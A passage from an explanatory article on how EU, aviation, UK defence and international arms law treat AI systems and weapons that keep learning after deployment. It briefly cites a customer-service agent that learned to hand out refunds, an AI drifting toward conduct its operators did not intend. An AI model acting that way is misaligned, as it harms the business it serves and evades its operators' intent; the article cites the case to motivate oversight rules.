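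Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from next. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds shows why such a rule is useful, although this part of the Act would cover that agent only if its use counted as high-risk.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Developers need to check the amended text before relying on either pair of dates. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so European armed forces can use it as a model but don't have to follow it.

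Civil aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval. It excludes online learning, so a manufacturer who wanted an airliner to learn in flight would have no accepted way to show that this was safe.

European rules allow changes to an aircraft's approved design and classify them as minor or major. An organisation with the right approval can clear minor changes itself. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's reliability, operational characteristics or other features that affect its safety. Gentler braking that lengthens a landing from 600 metres to 900 would be unlikely to count as minor. For a civil version of the landing aircraft, engineers would have to submit the learned setting to the agency for approval before any aircraft used it.

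### British guidance and international talks

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936, whose first part appeared in November 2024. The rules apply throughout a system's life, so developers still have duties after it enters service. Each defence organisation must also have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, whom a British commander can ask about a change. But the publication is a general framework for managing risk and has no counterpart to the FDA's plans.

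International law has no rule specifically on learning by weapons. States that have joined the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. If a weapon learns to choose targets in a new way, it arguably needs another review, but the protocol doesn't specify how much change makes a weapon new.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a clearer limit in 2021, asking states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal concerns a weapon's effects, not how it works, so it wouldn't necessarily ban all learning. A gun that can move its firing threshold only between 0.85 and 0.95 might still be predictable enough, but a weapon whose definition of a target can change without limit almost certainly wouldn't be, even if every change so far had been an improvement.

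China raised learning more directly in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. It listed five features that define such weapons, including the ability to learn and expand their functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". But a weapon had to have all five to meet the definition, and one of the others was that nobody could stop it once it had started. A ban based on that definition would not cover a learning weapon that people could still stop.

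Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. No treaty now in force sets a limit on learning in weapons. A protocol agreed at the conference would bind only the states that later accepted it.
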